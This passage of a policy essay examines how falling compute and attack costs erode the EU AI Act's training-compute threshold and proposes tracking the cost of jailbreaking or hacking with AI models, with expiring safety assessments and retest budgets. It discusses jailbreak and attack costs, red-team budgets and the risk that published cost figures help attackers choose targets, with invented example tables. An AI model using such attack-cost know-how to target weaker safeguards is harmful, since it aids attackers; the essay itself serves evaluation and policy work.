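| OpenAI | Highest settings, best available scaffolds | "Appropriate", no number | As needed |

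### Why a training threshold catches less over time

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. This number is easy to check before anyone tests the model. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less training, by a factor of about 2.8 a year on the Epoch AI estimate. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10²⁶ FLOPs to train:

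| Years later | Training needed for the same performance | Above the threshold? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOPs | Yes |
| 1 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | No |

After about 2.2 years, a developer can build a model with this ability and stay below the threshold. Some dangerous models may never have needed enough training to reach the threshold. Heim and Pilz give the example of specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with their hosts.

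The threshold also leaves out improvements made after training. If better tools raise a model's performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs performs like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵. Running a model on a larger token budget doesn't change its training compute either, even if it lets the model finish much longer hacking tasks.

The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter have almost the opposite concern, that the threshold will cover too many models. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may exceed 10²⁵ FLOPs within a few years, though they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 providers. Higher spending on training can push more models over the threshold at the same time as efficiency lets a growing share of the models with any fixed ability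 stay below it. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

The conflict comes partly from the purpose of the law. The drafters interpret systemic risk as risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, so an ability that was advanced in 2024 can fall outside the definition by 2027 without becoming any less harmful. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. To use this power well, the Commission would need to test smaller models instead of relying on their training compute.

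### The adaptation buffer

When a dangerous capability first appears, few people can afford it. The adaptation buffer is the time between then and when the capability becomes cheap and widely available, during which others can prepare. It resembles the critical period that Heim and Pilz describe, but ends when people can buy or download the capability cheaply, even if they could not train a model with that capability themselves.

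Testers could estimate the buffer by choosing a task, a success rate and a price that counts as cheap, then regularly measuring the lowest cost of reaching that success rate. This invented series is for a set of hacking exercises, with $100 as the cheap price:

| Date | Best hosted model, safeguards off | Best open-weight model |
|---|---:|---:|
| January 2027 | $2,000 | not reached |
| July 2027 | $600 | $900 |
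| January 2028 | $150 | $200 |
| July 2028 | $50 | $40 |

The buffer starts in January 2027, when the first model succeeds. It ends when the open-weight cost falls to $100, which happens in late March 2028 if the cost declines at a steady rate between the last two tests. The buffer is therefore almost 15 months. The hosted column is mainly an early warning, because an outside attacker would also have to pay to get past the safeguards.

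Suppose hospitals need 18 months to replace equipment that has flaws these models can exploit. They would have to start more than three months before any model showed the capability, so they would need a forecast as well as a measurement. The value of a buffer also depends on the field. Heim and Pilz suggest that leading developers could use their best models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers.

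Testers can't help people prepare for a capability until they notice it, and a small test budget delays that. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimates that thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year, while the capabilities it reveals soon become cheap. Cottier thinks imminent effects are hard to foresee without that spending. Expensive tests therefore give a rough idea of what attackers will later be able to do cheaply.

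### Objections to tracking

Many attacks on open-weight models already cost about a dollar or less, so further declines hardly matter and aren't worth tracking. Tracking is more useful where attacks still cost enough to stop some attackers, as with the closed models that FAR.AI's search failed to break.

Skill and access can also matter more than computing, and cheaper tokens don't directly lower the cost of either. This is a good reason to record labour and access separately, but not to ignore them, because AI can reduce the need for skill. AISI found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus when they used leading AI models instead of the internet alone. Carrying out the protocol would still take laboratory skill and equipment.

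Safety testing is becoming harder and more expensive. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they can't run large tests before release. One company that wanted to build a harder cyber benchmark would have had to buy unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Frequent testing can also leave too little time to improve the tests, which is why Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024.

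Retesting an old model avoids some of these costs because the tasks already exist, the model is on sale or free to download, and nobody is waiting to launch it. To measure what an attacker can do with $1,000, testers need to spend only about $1,000 on computing per attempt, however many tokens that buys. They could retest only the models whose earlier results came close to a danger threshold. They would still need to replace tasks that have become too easy, and companies would have to give them access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with companies because that access is voluntary.

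Published cost figures could help attackers choose a target by showing, for example, that one model is hundreds of times cheaper to jailbreak than another. Attackers can also learn this by trying several models, but the figures save them time. Testers can reduce the harm by telling the developer first, publishing a range instead of an exact amount, and withholding the method. Anthropic's risk reports are an example to follow. The company can remove dangerous details from the public version, but it has to disclose that it has done so and share the full report with at least 200 employees.

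Tracking efficiency progress only requires someone to measure the effects of research after it comes out. It need not lead to restrictions on efficiency research. Such restrictions would be hard to justify because the same research makes medical software cheaper and helped cut the cost of Anthropic's monitors, and because researchers rarely know which attacks a faster serving method will help.

### What a tracked assessment would contain

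Wei argues that safety evaluations should account for the attacker's computing budget and be updated continually. In the $36 hacking-agent experiment, a Princeton team plotted performance against cost instead of reporting a single score. Such curves could also matter in court, because liability under US negligence law depends partly on whether a company could have foreseen a risk. Wei suggests that the cost of a harmful modification is evidence of how foreseeable it was.

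An assessment for tracking could look like this invented example:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | A hosted model, in the version sold on 1 March 2027 |
| Task | Break into a practice company network |
| Cost of a 50% chance of success | $9,000 in tokens |
| Labour and access | 10 hours of skilled work, one verified account |
| Largest budget tried | $20,000 |
| Tools | Best scaffold and helper models available in March 2027 |
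| Expiry date | 1 March 2028 |

The developer in this example worries about attackers who can spend $1,000 on tokens. If the token bill falls threefold a year, as the developer expects, it will reach $1,000 in two years. Since such forecasts are often wrong, the developer sets the assessment to expire after one year, much as standards bodies retire a cipher before attacks on it become affordable. It would retest sooner if the price dropped sharply, someone published a much better scaffold, or the weights leaked. If every attack it tested had failed, it would record the amount spent as a lower bound on the cost of a successful attack and base the expiry date on that.

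At the retest, the testers run the same tasks twice, once with the old tools and once with the best current ones. Suppose the cost has fallen to $4,500 with the old tools and $1,500 with the new ones. Cheaper tokens account for a twofold fall and better tools for a further threefold, so the cost has fallen sixfold in total, twice as fast as the developer had predicted. If that pace continues, the cost will reach $1,000 in less than three months, so the developer has to strengthen the safeguards, limit access or withdraw the model.

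The developer of an open-weight model has none of these options after release, so it needs to test for future attackers in advance. It can approximate their cheaper tokens and better tools by giving its testers a larger budget:

test budget = attacker's budget × (yearly fall in cost)^(years covered)

For an attacker with $1,000, this gives:

| Years covered | Cost halves each year | Cost falls fourfold each year |
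|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 | $8,000 | $64,000 |
| 5 | $32,000 | $1,024,000 |

A developer could easily afford to cover three years of efficiency progress at either rate, but covering five years at the faster rate would cost more than $1 million for a single task. Even a larger budget doesn't let it test a method that nobody has invented yet. An open-weight assessment should therefore still have an expiry date. The developer can't recall the model when the assessment expires, but it can retest it and warn the people who need to prepare.

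Governments would have to track the lowest cost of an attack using any model, since no developer is responsible for that figure. Those who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice found that nobody at the European AI Office had the job of following technical trends, and recommended a foresight unit to do it. They also suggested reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. If the cost of an attack falls fivefold a year, it will fall 25-fold between such reviews.
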